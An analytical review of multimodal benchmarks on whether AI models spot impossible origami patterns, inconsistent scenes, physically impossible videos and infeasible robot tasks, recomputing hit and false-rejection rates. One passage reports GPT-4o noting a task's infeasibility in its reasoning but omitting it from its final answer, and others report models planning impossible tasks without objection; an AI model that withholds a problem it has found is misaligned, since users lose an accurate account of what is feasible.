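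GamiBench alters each foldable pattern until it breaks a rule, for instance by making the mountain and valley folds inconsistent, and confirms the violation with a checker in the drawing program Oriedita. A single bad vertex makes a pattern impossible to fold, so a model could reject it by counting the red and blue lines (mountains and valleys) at each interior vertex or by comparing angles, without imagining the folded sheet. The model would still have to find the bad vertex in a picture that may have well over 40 creases. In the paper's butterfly example, some creases switch between mountain and valley and others disappear, so a foldable pattern and its impossible version can differ by more than one change.

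### Impossible to fold flat or impossible to fold?

The GamiBench prompt includes nothing about folding flat, and the candidate answers are pictures of three-dimensional models. A vertex that can't fold flat may still fold partway, so the requirement that the paper fold flat is another unstated assumption, like the one about which beam section to use.

In *Rigid Origami Vertices*, Abel, Cantarella and colleagues (2015) worked out exactly when a single vertex can fold with stiff panels joined by hinges. If the choice of mountains and valleys is open, the vertex must have at least four creases, every angle must be less than 180°, and the creases must not form just two straight lines crossing. The altered vertex, with angles of 90°, 45°, 100° and 125°, meets all these conditions, so it can fold into a three-dimensional shape even though it breaks Kawasaki's theorem.

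If the drawing specifies which creases are mountains and which are valleys, as GamiBench's drawings do, the condition is stricter. The vertex must have three creases of one kind with less than 180° between each and the next (or four of one kind forming a cross), plus at least one crease of the other kind. The altered vertex still meets this condition if the crease between the 45° and 100° panels is a valley and the other three are mountains, because the angles between the mountains are then 90°, 145° and 125°.

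If equal numbers of mountain and valley creases meet at a point, the pattern breaks Maekawa's theorem and can't fold flat, but it may still fold partway. With stiff panels, two mountains and two valleys can't fold at all, because folding needs at least three creases of one kind. Six evenly spaced creases that alternate between mountain and valley can fold partway, because the three mountains are 120° apart. Real paper also bends between the creases, so it can fold in some patterns that stiff panels can't.

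So a violation of either theorem proves only that a pattern can't fold flat, and some of GamiBench's "impossible" patterns might still fold into a shape that isn't flat. It's unclear how many, because the result covers a single vertex, and a sheet with dozens of vertices has further constraints. A model that picks one of the four pictures is probably still wrong, since none of them shows a shape folded from the altered pattern. But "none of these" would be a safer label for the right answer than "This fold is impossible".

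### The scores

For each foldable pattern, the model sees the crease pattern, one picture of the correct shape and three pictures chosen at random from the rest of the collection, and replies with a letter from A to E. The paper's "impossible fold selection rate" is defined as the share of foldable patterns that a model wrongly labels impossible, so it is the false rejection rate *F*. The table below compares it with *H*, the rejection rate on impossible patterns, for eight of the models.

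| Model | Right shape, foldable patterns | *H* | *F* as listed | *H* − *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64.0% | 8.4% | 25.0% | −16.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 10.2% | 15.5% | −5.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 41.5% | 8.4% | 19.8% | −11.4 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 39.6% | 0.0% | 26.2% | −26.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.7% | 14.1% | 34.5% | −20.4 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 35.2% | 3.1% | 30.6% | −27.5 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 30.4% | 28.3% | 21.8% | +6.5 |
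| Mistral-Medium-3.1 | 25.7% | 41.1% | 23.4% | +17.7 |

(GamiBench scores simple patterns, with fewer than 40 creases, separately from complex ones. Its overall figures give the two groups equal weight although there are nearly three times as many complex patterns, and the *F* column here follows the same method.)

Over all 21 models, *H* averages 9.7%. Only GPT-4o-Mini and Mistral-Medium-3.1 have a positive *H* − *F*.

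A difference far below zero, unlike one near zero, means that the model responds to whatever separates the two groups, but in the wrong direction. Swapping Llama-4-Scout's "possible" and "impossible" answers would make it a useful detector. Chance can't explain its result, because if it rejected 26.2% of patterns regardless of content, the probability of rejecting none of about 181 impossible ones would be 0.738¹⁸¹, or roughly 1 in 10²⁴.

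### Can a dislike of option E explain it?

The GamiBench paper notes this result in the two Llama-4 models, Scout and Maverick, and attributes it to a bias against option E when the item is impossible. But a general reluctance to choose E would lower both *H* and *F*. A model that avoided E only on impossible items would first have to recognise them, so the explanation assumes the ability that the test is supposed to measure.

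A general reluctance to choose E is plausible, though, because the prompt encourages it. The prompt first states that "only one of the candidate models corresponds exactly" to the folded pattern, and only later offers E for cases where "none of the four models are possible". An AI model that takes the first statement literally has no reason ever to choose E. The description of E is also awkward, since all four pictures show shapes that can exist. This wording could explain why 19 of the 21 AI models rejected 18% or less of the impossible patterns, when picking a letter at random would reject 20%, but not why they would reject a larger share of the foldable ones.

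The double meaning of E doesn't help explain an *H* well below *F* either. On a foldable pattern, a model might fail to recognise the correct shape and choose E to mean "none of these", which would raise *F*. On an impossible pattern, the effect depends on which four pictures the model sees, and the paper doesn't specify them. If none resembles the pattern, "none of these" is a natural answer and *H* should be high. If the shape of the original, foldable version is among them, a model that goes by resemblance will tend to choose the butterfly for the damaged butterfly pattern, which could make *H* as low as *F*. *H* would fall well below *F* only if the damaged patterns looked more like the finished shape than the intact ones do.

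### Signs of a reporting error

The percentages suggest a simpler explanation, because each one is a count divided by a number of items. The accuracies on foldable patterns are all multiples of 1/49 for simple patterns and 1/137 for complex ones, and 49 and 137 add up to the expected 186. The rejection rates on impossible patterns fit 49 or 50 simple patterns and 132 complex ones, which is only four or five short of 186.

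The false rejection rates don't fit samples of 49 simple and 137 complex patterns. Across both columns, 41 of the 42 entries are multiples of 1/126. The simple column lists 22.2% seven times, which is impossible with 49 patterns because 10 out of 49 is 20.4% and 11 out of 49 is 22.4%. The columns are also too similar. They differ by 1.6 points or less for 17 of the 21 models, when chance alone would usually separate samples of these sizes by several points. Both columns appear to come from the same 126 items, though it's unclear what those items were.

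The paper's text gives typical false rejection rates (*F*) of 0 to 14% for the closed models, but its table lists 15.1% to 34.9%. The lower range matches the table's rejection rates on simple *impossible* patterns (*H*) for every closed model except GPT-4o-Mini. The text describes these low rates as a failure to identify impossible folds, which makes sense for *H* but not for *F*. It also cites "selection rates" of 27.6% for Mistral-Medium-3.1 and 14.8% for GPT-4o-Mini, which match neither column.

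Other results also differ between the text and the table. When a model answered correctly, the team showed it the same correct shape from a different side and checked whether it was right again. GPT-5 was right again 88% to 89% of the time according to the table, but 65% to 70% according to the text. Models did 10% to 15% better on simple patterns than on complex ones according to the text, but the accuracies in the table average 38.9% for simple patterns and 38.7% for complex ones.

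This evidence makes a reporting error much more likely than 19 models having inverted judgment, though it doesn't show what the column of false rejection rates contains. The Llama-4 asymmetry shouldn't count as a finding about models until someone reproduces it.

### What the low rejection rates can still establish

Even without a reliable *F*, we can put an upper limit on *H* − *F*. A false rejection rate can't be negative, so the difference can't exceed *H*. It is therefore at most 8.4 points for GPT-5 and at most 18 for every other model except GPT-4o-Mini and Mistral-Medium-3.1. Nearly all the models were close to useless as filters for bad crease patterns under this prompt.

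Whether the models had some hidden ability to tell the patterns apart depends on how often they rejected foldable ones. If GPT-5 rejected 8.4% of the foldable patterns, its *d′* was zero. If it rejected only 0.5%, its *d′* was about 1.2, which would mean it was moderately sensitive to the difference but strongly biased against choosing E. In that case, a less leading prompt might have raised *H* a good deal, but GamiBench used a single prompt throughout.

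Mistral-Medium-3.1 has the opposite problem. It has the highest rejection rate on impossible patterns (41.1%) and the lowest accuracy on foldable ones (25.7%). A model that rejected 41% of all patterns at random and found the right shape for 44% of the rest would get both scores. That 44% would be ordinary, since several other models do about as well. Mistral's top score on impossible patterns may therefore reflect a general tendency to reject patterns rather than an ability to recognize impossible ones.

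GamiBench also has no human scores. The nearest substitute is *ORIGAMISPACE* (2025), in which models look at a crease pattern and choose the name of the finished model from four options. Ordinary people got 51.2% right, experts 98.5%, and the best AI model, GPT-4o, 42.7%. Most people can't read a crease pattern, it seems, and a model that can't do so either isn't failing at common sense. The experts' score shows that the information is there for someone who knows how to look. The study didn't ask anyone to spot impossible patterns, though. Its software does that instead, returning an error message when a pattern written by a model can't fold. (The paper gives Kawasaki's theorem as the angles around a vertex adding up to 360°. That holds at any point inside a flat sheet, so it wouldn't rule anything out.)

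### Newer models

All the models in GamiBench date from 2025 or earlier. Agarwal and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, on a related task. It was given a picture of a partly folded sheet and had to choose which of four pictures showed the next step. GPT-5.4 was right 92.1% of the time when the three wrong options came from unrelated origami designs, but about 38% of the time when they came from the same folding sequence. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Qwen3-VL-32B did best on the harder version, scoring 43.4%, compared with 96.2% on the easier one.

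Another experiment, closer to the problem of a few altered creases, also gives the model the exact folding instruction. Each wrong option shows the result of changing one part of that instruction, such as the position of the fold or the layers of paper it goes through. Three sizes of Qwen3-VL scored between 29.4% and 35.4%, where guessing would again score 25%, and the largest did no better than the middle one. Models that miss the effect of a changed fold would probably also miss a changed crease and match a damaged butterfly pattern to a butterfly.

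That is an inference, because Agarwal and colleagues offer no "impossible" option, and their software discards invalid folds before any model sees them. In *OrigamiBench*, an earlier version of the project, models propose folds and get feedback from the software on whether each one is physically valid, so the program again determines feasibility. *Paper Folding Puzzles* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on symmetry and three-dimensional reasoning. Most scored near chance and trailed humans by more than 30%. These low scores fit the general picture, but they don't measure either kind of error.

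There appear to be no published results on rejecting impossible crease patterns for any model released in 2026. Neither the front page of the *GamiBench* repository nor the notes to the code's first public release, in February 2026, include a table of scores or a correction to the paper. The code can regenerate the questions from a fixed random seed and test the foldable and impossible patterns in a single run. Anyone with access to the models could count how often each one answers E on the 186 foldable patterns, which would supply the missing *F*. They could then repeat the test without telling the models that one of the candidates is correct.

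## Do models notice impossible scenes in pictures and videos?

Pictures and videos of everyday scenes allow a fairer comparison between models and people, because almost anyone can see that a piano shouldn't hang in mid-air, while few people can read a crease pattern. People usually do much better than models on these scenes. The true size of the gap is harder to determine, because nobody can film an impossible event. Researchers edit or generate the impossible items instead, and a model may score well just by detecting the editing.

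### One object that doesn't fit the room

Khangaonkar, Rad and Pirsiavash (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies*, tested whether models notice when two pictures can't show the same room. They started with three views of a photorealistic computer-generated interior. They erased one object, such as a chair, from the second view, filled the gap with software, and pasted in the same chair as it appeared in the third view. The chair is then at the wrong angle, while everything else in the second view still agrees with the first. The objects in the first view are labeled with letters, and the person or model has to name the one that doesn't match between the two views.

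People found it in 84.8% of the 615 pairs. The best model, GPT-5 on its low reasoning setting, found it in 34.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 29%, GPT-4o 19.0%, and Gemma 3 12B 8.5%, just above the 7.9% expected from guessing. Longer reasoning didn't help, and GPT-5 dropped to 30.2% on its high setting.

Pasting can leave traces, so the team ran two controls. In one, they cut out the object and pasted the same view of it back, which leaves the traces but creates no inconsistency. In the other, they left the second picture unedited. The table shows how often four models named the target object in each case.

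| Model | Inconsistent object | Edited, but consistent | Not edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (low) | 34.2% | 15.1% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (medium) | 29.4% | 13.8% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 27.6% | 21.3% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 24.7% | 19.5% | 20.7% |

The last two columns are nearly the same, so the traces make no visible difference. But the last column is well above 7.9%, even though nothing in those pictures is wrong. The targets are all fairly large objects that appear in every view, and models probably tend to name such objects anyway. So for Qwen3-VL 8B, 22% is a better baseline than 7.9%, and the impossible chair adds less than 6 points to that. For GPT-5 it adds about 20 points, so GPT-5 detects something.

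GPT-5 also found 45.4% of the distant objects but only 27.3% of the close ones, while people scored about 84% on both. Objects that ended up visibly tilted were somewhat easier for both people and models. When the object isn't tilted, the pictures are impossible only if nothing in the room moved between the two shots, which is an unstated assumption of the kind discussed earlier. If somebody had turned the chair, the pictures could look much the same.

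Every pair contains a misfit and the prompt asks the model to identify it, so this test can't measure a false rejection rate. It also doesn't show whether a model would point out the problem without being asked.

### Odd pictures and impossible ones

Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, cover a wider range of strange scenes. GPT-4.1 wrote captions for scenes that defy common sense, an image generator drew them, and five people removed the failures. Each picture comes with six multiple-choice questions about details such as colour, number and what is odd. The main score gives credit for a picture only if all six answers are right. People scored 96.0%, while GPT-4.1, the best of eight models, scored 60.0%. On ordinary pictures made in the same way, GPT-4.1 scored 86.1%.

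| Kind of violation | Example | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | LLaVA-NeXT-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | A boat in a bathroom | 62.3% | 55.3% | 42.5% |
| Size | A cat towering over a city | 62.2% | 52.1% | 34.8% |
| Physics | A full glass of water in mid-air | 61.6% | 50.7% | 35.6% |
| Attribute | A black banana | 58.9% | 52.1% | 38.1% |
| Function or state | A burning ice cube | 45.5% | 40.0% | 32.7% |

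Objects in the wrong place were the easiest category for all eight models, and wrong functions or states were the hardest for six. Lin and colleagues call performance on the latter category near-random. That's too harsh, because random guessing would get all six five-option questions right for about one picture in 16,000.

One result really is close to chance. On a hand-picked set of items that break the usual associations, the models had to judge whether an object was counterintuitive. GPT-4.1 got 30.9% right, GPT-4o 28.3% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 24.9%, where guessing gives 20%. Yet GPT-4.1 scored 71.6% when it had to pick the option that described the anomaly. Matching a strange caption to a strange picture evidently doesn't require a judgment that anything is wrong. (The scoring script also records option A whenever a reply contains no letter, which blurs all these figures a little.)

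The benchmark is only partly about impossibility. Some of its pictures show things that are unusual but possible, such as an overripe black banana or a boat in a bathroom. Lin and colleagues replaced the question about counterintuitive objects with one about function for the ordinary pictures, so there is no false rejection rate here either. The models are also old by now; the newest is GPT-4.1.

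### A video test that models can pass without the video

Videos can show impossible events that no single frame can, such as a ball vanishing halfway across a table. The best-known early collection is Impossible Videos, which Bai, Ci and Shou published in 2025. Each of its multiple-choice questions has one plausible answer and four implausible ones, and the wording hints that something is wrong. In *TRAVL*, Motamed, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave language models the questions about the collection's physics videos without the videos themselves. GPT-4o got 51.2% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 46%, while random guessing would get 20%. A score on those questions is therefore weak evidence of what a model sees, and the team used the videos only as training material.

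The researchers' own test, ImplausiBench, has 150 real videos and 150 impossible counterparts. They made each counterpart by giving a video generator the first frame of the real video and a caption, and retrying until the result clearly broke a physical law. Objects in these videos float, teleport, merge or pass through each other. Both videos in a pair share one question with the same seven options, so the options can't reveal the answer. Three describe plausible events, three describe implausible ones and one is "None of the above".

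The team rewrote the answer options whenever a model did too well without the video. GPT-4o then scored about 22% on both halves without the video, compared with 14.3% for guessing. On 150 questions, that is 33 correct answers instead of about 21, so the text still gives slight clues to the answers.

It matters less because the main results don't use the list directly. The models answered an open question about whether the events looked real or implausible and why, and human judges decided whether each answer fitted the video. A model gets credit on an impossible video only if it describes what went wrong.

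| Model | Impossible videos | Real videos |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.3% | 100.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 84.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 18.7% | 96.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 3.3% | 98.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, ordinary fine-tuning | 34.0% | 45.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, TRAVL | 52.7% | 47.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did fairly well. It missed more than half of the violations, but it correctly explained 62 and made no mistakes on 150 real videos, so the violations it reported were worth taking seriously. The original release of LLaVA-NeXT accepted almost everything.

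### What TRAVL training changes

TRAVL fine-tunes an existing model, meaning it trains the model further on a small, specialised set of examples. Video models usually cut each frame into small patches and encode every frame separately, so they lose track of what moved where. TRAVL adds a step that combines information from patches within a frame, which should expose a deformed or duplicated object. A second step links patches across frames, but only along paths found by a separate tracking program, so that patches showing a rolling ball connect to each other and not to the wall behind it. TRAVL trains only these new parts and the adapter that feeds the language model.

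The table above seems to show TRAVL turning a useless detector into the best one, at the price of half the real videos. Motamed and colleagues also ran a plain two-way version in which the model only labels each video plausible or implausible. That allows the calculation from signal detection theory:

| LLaVA-NeXT | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 10.0% | 1.3% | 0.93 | 1.75 |
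| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.3% | 54.7% | 0.85 | −0.54 |
| TRAVL | 84.0% | 42.7% | 1.18 | −0.40 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples raised detection from 10% to 83% without improving sensitivity at all. It moved the threshold, and the model went from accepting nearly everything to rejecting most things. The extra steps in TRAVL then seem to add some real discrimination, about 0.3 on *d′*. With 150 videos of each kind, chance alone could produce a difference of that size, so I'd call it promising rather than settled. (Motamed and colleagues argue that the released model's 98.7% on real videos is misleading because it comes from a default answer. They're right, but the same caution applies to a detection rate of 84% from a model that rejects 43% of real footage.)

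### Telling the model that AI made the video

A prompt can also move the threshold, as *AgentAbstain* showed. In *PhyDetEx*, Wang, Wang and Zhang (2025) asked five open-weight models whether the motion in a video "adheres to the real world", using 535 physics violations from Impossible Videos and 650 real videos. The prompt either didn't mention where the video came from, said that AI may have generated it, or said that AI had generated it. Each cell of the first two data columns below gives the rates for these three conditions in that order. The last two columns give *d′* and *c* for the first and third conditions, calculated from the published accuracies.

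| Model | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 8B | 52, 69, 87% | 23, 25, 52% | 0.79, 1.10 | 0.34, −0.59 |
| InternVL2.5 26B | 65, 82, 90% | 22, 40, 48% | 1.16, 1.35 | 0.19, −0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 53, 62, 65% | 26, 28, 30% | 0.72, 0.90 | 0.28, 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 46, 53, 61% | 5, 13, 18% | 1.51, 1.21 | 0.86, 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 51, 50, 56% | 12, 11, 13% | 1.23, 1.28 | 0.58, 0.49 |

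The prompt mostly changed the models' bias. Averaged over the five models, bias (*c*) fell from 0.45 to −0.07, while sensitivity (*d′*) rose only from 1.08 to 1.17. Qwen2.5-VL 32B lost as much sensitivity as the smallest InternVL model gained, and the prompt barely affected the largest Qwen model.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have a latent understanding of physics but don't apply it because they assume that videos are real. They cite the fact that explanations also improved when the prompt revealed the source. The lower threshold alone could explain this improvement, since a model that has just called a video realistic won't describe the violation in it. The third prompt was also false for all 650 real videos, and with it the InternVL models rejected about half of them. Adding "this is AI-generated" to a prompt therefore makes the check stricter but also produces many more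 false alarms.

Fine-tuning did more. Wang and colleagues took 2,588 real videos, rewrote the caption of each so that something impossible happens in the same setting, and had a video generator produce the impossible version. They trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B on these pairs to give a verdict and a reason, and called the result PhyDetEx. On their own test of 500 other videos, detection rose from 57.2% to 75.6% and false rejections fell from 13.6% to 10.8%. Both errors shrank, and *d′* went from 1.28 to 1.93. On Impossible Videos the trained model reached an *H* of 86.4% and an *F* of 12.9%, for a *d′* of 2.23. (The paper gives two different starting points for that comparison. The untrained model's figures in the main results match the condition in which the prompt says that AI made the video. Its *d′* is below 1 either way.)

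The results depended heavily on the mix of training examples. A version trained only on impossible videos rejected every test video. Another version, trained with unpaired videos in place of some of the pairs, accepted nearly every video and caught 2.4% of the violations.

That second version still has an F1 score of 71.3%, but F1 can hide a model's habit of calling everything plausible, even though Wang and colleagues recommend it as a guard against that. F1 combines how many items of a target class a model finds with how often it is right when it names that class. Their figures only work out if the target class is the plausible videos, in which case a program that always answers "plausible" scores 71% on Impossible Videos. The untrained Qwen2.5-VL 7B scores 70.3%.

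### "Is this generated?" and "does this break physics?"

In Impossible Videos, every impossible video comes from a generator and every feasible one from a camera. A program that could recognise AI-made footage, perhaps from a slight shimmer in the textures, would get a perfect score without using any physics. ImplausiBench has the same weakness in its two-way version, because a shared first frame doesn't stop the later frames from looking generated. Its main scores require models to name the violation, which protects against this shortcut, but only on the impossible videos.

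To address this problem, Wang and colleagues included 102 generated but physically sound videos among the 250 feasible ones in their test. But a model that only detected AI footage would still reject all 250 impossible videos and wrongly reject only those 102 feasible ones, for an overall accuracy of 79.6%, close to PhyDetEx's 82.4%. PhyDetEx's training could also have taught it to detect AI footage, since the feasible video in each training pair is real and the impossible one is generated.

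The false rejections limit how much of the result the shortcut can explain. PhyDetEx rejected 27 feasible videos. Even if all of them were generated, it rejected at most 26% of the feasible generated videos, compared with 75.6% of the impossible ones. Its *d′* on generated videos alone is therefore at least 1.3. The same worst-case calculation gives a *d′* of at least 0.6 for the untrained model. PhyDetEx must therefore be using some cue other than AI origin to separate the two groups. That cue may not be physics. Most of the impossible videos come from one small generator, while the feasible ones were chosen for high quality, so PhyDetEx might be detecting poor rendering.

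For *PhysicalRealismBench*, the AI company Reka rendered 250 simulated scenes twice, once with correct physics and once with a single programmed violation, such as an object that disappears or passes through another. Both versions come from the same software and have the same textures and lighting, so a model can't tell them apart by recognising synthetic footage. The benchmark also includes 50 videos in which an object goes behind an obstacle and comes out again as it should, which would catch a model that reports a violation whenever something goes out of sight.

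For each video, the model must judge whether any of several physical laws is broken and, if so, identify the object responsible and the frames. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an F1 score of 39.5%. Violations are the target class, so a model that never reports one scores zero, and a reported violation counts as correct only if the object and frames are also right. The score therefore combines detecting violations with locating them, and Reka doesn't give a separate false rejection rate. Reka's page is undated and looks unfinished (it contains the placeholder "range from X to Y"), so the score is best treated as provisional. Reka also observed that when an object vanished near the edge of the picture, models often gave the ordinary explanation that it had left the scene, even when it wasn't moving outward.

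IntPhys2, an older simulated set, has 253 scenes, each with two possible and two impossible outcomes. *PhiZero* (2026) describes the videos in each comparison as matched in appearance and differing mainly in whether they obey the physical principle in question. *PhysMRV* (2026), which reuses both IntPhys2 and ImplausiBench, scores verdicts on whether a video is possible by averaging the accuracy on possible videos with the accuracy on impossible ones, to offset response bias.

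Simulated scenes are simpler than real ones. A model that detects impossible events among a few solid objects on a textured floor may not detect them in a kitchen with steam, dough and running water.

### People and newer models on the same videos

*Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison between people and fairly recent models. Sixteen untrained viewers and ten models, including Gemini 3.0 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, judged whether each clip looked physically realistic. Half the clips were real, and half were generated clips that the team had already screened for clear physical glitches. The score is Youden's *J* (*H* − *F*).

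| | People, range over five video generators | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Third-person videos | 24.9–37.1 points | 19.1 points |
| First-person kitchen videos | 48.4–61.8 points | 9.8 points |

People far outperform models on the kitchen videos, where Gemini 3.0 Pro missed at least 90% of the glitchy clips. Their lead is smaller on third-person videos, and a difference of 25 to 37 points is too small to support Zhang and colleagues' description of human detection as "reliable". Viewers were told to call a clip realistic unless they saw a clear glitch, which would have made them lenient.

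Giving the models more frames or turning on explicit reasoning did little to improve their scores. On third-person videos from the generator Kling 2.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro's score fell from 13.7 to 8.1 points as the number of frames per second rose from one to ten. Explicit reasoning changed the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 by at most 2 points.

Reka objects that this design confuses being generated with having a glitch, which is true for both people and models. But this should inflate scores, since a model could do well just by spotting AI footage. The result is stronger because the models still scored so low. They either didn't recognise the generated clips or didn't treat being generated as a sign of a glitch.

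*PhysVista* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the newest models with published results, in October. One task is to rate the physical plausibility of a video from 1 to 5. GPT-6 Sol's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the reference ratings (1 would mean the same order throughout), up from 0.33 for GPT-5.2. Opus 5.5 reached 0.57, up from 0.45 for Opus 4.6. This looks like solid progress, though some of it could again come from recognising AI footage, because every real video automatically gets a reference rating of 5.

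In a second task, models see two videos and judge which is more plausible. Opus 5.5 got 57% right and GPT-6 Sol 54%, while a much smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 59%. All the scores are whole percentages, which suggests the test used about 100 pairs, too few to rank these three models. Models did best when one video was real and the other generated, and clearly worse when both were generated and similar in content. When both were real, the models tended to pick one, although the right answer was that neither is more plausible. Peng and colleagues give no human scores for these tasks, so we don't know how far the models are from human performance.

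The ratings also show how differently models behave when they aren't sure. Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B gave the top mark to a large share of all videos, real or generated. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 leaned toward the bottom mark and did very badly on real footage. If used to screen videos, either of the first two models would let most violations through, while either of the other two would reject a lot of real footage.

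## Do robot planners refuse tasks that the scene makes impossible?

Vision-language models usually plan an impossible robot task as if it could be done, unless the prompt says they may refuse. The main tests of general-purpose models contain no feasible tasks, so little is known about how often the models would refuse those too.

In these robot planning tasks, the impossibility also comes from the combination of picture and request, whereas a video of a ball passing through a table is impossible by itself. The picture may show an ordinary lobby with a mattress leaning beside an elevator half its width, and the request sounds ordinary too: "Plan how to slide the king-size mattress into that small elevator." The request presupposes that a plan exists, so the model has to look for a problem nobody mentioned and then contradict the user.

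### Mattresses, corridors and missing screwdrivers

The mattress example comes from *Hidden in Plain Sight*. To build its feasibility category, Yan and colleagues had a language model propose pairs of a task and a scene, each violating one of the nine constraints listed earlier. People checked the pairs, and GPT-4o drew the scenes. Of the 250 proposals, 158 remained. In one, a robot must deliver a package along a warehouse aisle that stacked pallets block completely. In another, the task is to tighten Phillips screws with the tools on a workbench that has only flat-head screwdrivers.

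Six models received the picture and the task. A reply counted as correct if it noted that the task wasn't feasible and either refused or proposed a workaround. The team also asked the models directly whether the task was possible. In a third condition, they repeated the original request but first told the models to be cautious and put correctness above compliance.

| Model | Objected unprompted | Answered "no" when asked directly | Objected when told to be cautious |
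|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.8% | 78.5% | 62.7% |
| GPT-4o | 31.6% | 89.8% | 68.3% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 17.7% | 87.3% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 10.8% | 75.9% | 24.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 5.1% | 25.9% | 12.7% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 1.9% | 67.1% | 22.8% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that the models have the necessary skills but don't use them unprompted. The second column is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the category has no feasible scenes and the right answer to the direct question is therefore always "no". The paper describes its yes/no questions as balanced overall, but the "yes" answers all come from the categories on ambiguity and contradiction. Qwen2.5-VL got 96.5% of the questions about missing objects right, where the answer is "no", but only 3.3% of those about contradictions, where it is "yes". It was evidently saying "no" to nearly everything, so it could have scored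 its 75.9% on feasibility without looking at the scene.

The evidence for o3 is stronger. It correctly answered 97.6% of the ambiguity questions and 75.4% of the contradiction questions, so it doesn't just answer "no" by default. But those questions don't test whether it would wrongly reject a mattress that fits, and neither does the cautious prompt. The prompt more than doubled GPT-4o's rate of objections, which could reflect better detection or just a lower threshold for objecting.

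GPT-4o's reasoning sometimes identifies a problem that its answer omits. When the team asked for the reasoning and final answer separately, the infeasibility appeared in the reasoning in 46.8% of cases but in the answer in only 26.6%. (The same gap appears in engineering problems.) For o3, both figures were 20.3%, half its rate without the instruction to separate them.

In another experiment, the models could ask the user one question instead of answering. The results pool all four categories of flawed request. GPT-4o asked in 52% of cases and o3 in 14%, and nearly all their questions concerned the hidden flaw. When the prompt required a question, 96% of GPT-4o's questions and 95% of o3's concerned the flaw. The models can apparently find the flaw when they have to ask a question. But a robot that must always ask will also interrupt every feasible task, and the experiment included no feasible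 scenes, so it's unknown how often the robot would ask about a problem that doesn't exist.

A few of the labels are doubtful too. One scene has a grand piano and a doorway described as "barely piano's width". Movers normally take the legs off a grand piano and turn it on its side, so a model that plans the move may be right.

### A keyboard in a cup

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) introduces a much larger test, RoboAbstention. It pairs 1,250 images from five robotics datasets with 6,069 instructions in eight categories. Only 50 of the instructions, or 0.8%, are physically infeasible.

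All 50 impossible tasks involve putting an object into a container that is too small for it, such as a keyboard into a cup. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first listed the objects and places in each image and gave each a size class, from extra small to extra large. A program then paired movable objects with containers too small for them and filled in a template. This makes the labels easy to audit, but they are only as good as the size estimates, which come from a vision-language model rather than physical measurements.

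The table compares these instructions with three other categories. A "missing object" instruction names something absent from the scene. An "ambiguous" instruction has a description that fits several objects. A "false premise" instruction is a request for something already done, such as turning off a monitor that is off.

| Model | Physically infeasible (50) | Missing object (1,250) | Ambiguous (420) | False premise (957) |
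|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.0% | 75.2% | 6.0% | 28.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 10.0% | 23.2% | 1.4% | 7.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.0% | 47.7% | 3.8% | 15.5% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 6.0% | 31.7% | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.0% | 59.4% | 2.4% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.0% | 10.4% | 0.0% | 3.6% |

The figures are abstention rates. GPT-5.4 abstained on one of the 50 infeasible instructions, and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model made for robots, abstained on three. With so few items the ranking is uncertain (the 95% interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash runs from 16% to 40%), but every model clearly accepted most of them. The best overall abstention rate, 39.0%, is almost no evidence of how well models recognize physical limits, because so few of the instructions test them. The ambiguous instructions can be carried out, and a user may well be happy with a robot that picks up one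 of two red bowls.

The prompt probably explains part of the compliance, because it instructed each model to respond with what it would do to complete the task and didn't mention refusing. On a subset of 1,000 instructions, Yeke and colleagues added a policy listing when to abstain, with worked examples. Abstention by Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 rose from 18.2% to 93.6% overall, and to 100% on physical infeasibility. That 100% may be based on about eight instructions, if the subset had the same mix as the whole. One worked example, a request to put a chair inside a mug, was also very close to the test items.

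RoboAbstention has no feasible instructions, so it doesn't measure how many of those the new prompt would make the robot refuse. More reasoning didn't help overall. GPT-5.4 Mini's overall abstention rate fell from 14.2% with reasoning off to 9.8% on the high setting. On the 50 infeasible instructions, abstentions rose from none to four, too small a change to interpret.

### Constraint questions and an upside-down plate

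*PAC Bench* (Gundawar, Sagar and Senanayake, 2025) tests constraints more directly, with questions such as whether a robot can stack one object on another and, if not, why. Its 40 simulated scenes, each shown from three angles, include size mismatches, blocked objects, unstable stacks and objects out of reach. Most models scored zero on size mismatches from every angle. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the paper ranks first, averaged 25.8% over the simulated scenes. Qwen 3's individual scores on the same scenes average 30.8%, though the paper lists its overall average as 3.3%. On blocked objects, Gemini scored 90% from the front but 30% from the robot's own viewpoint, so it wasn't reliably identifying which block held up another.

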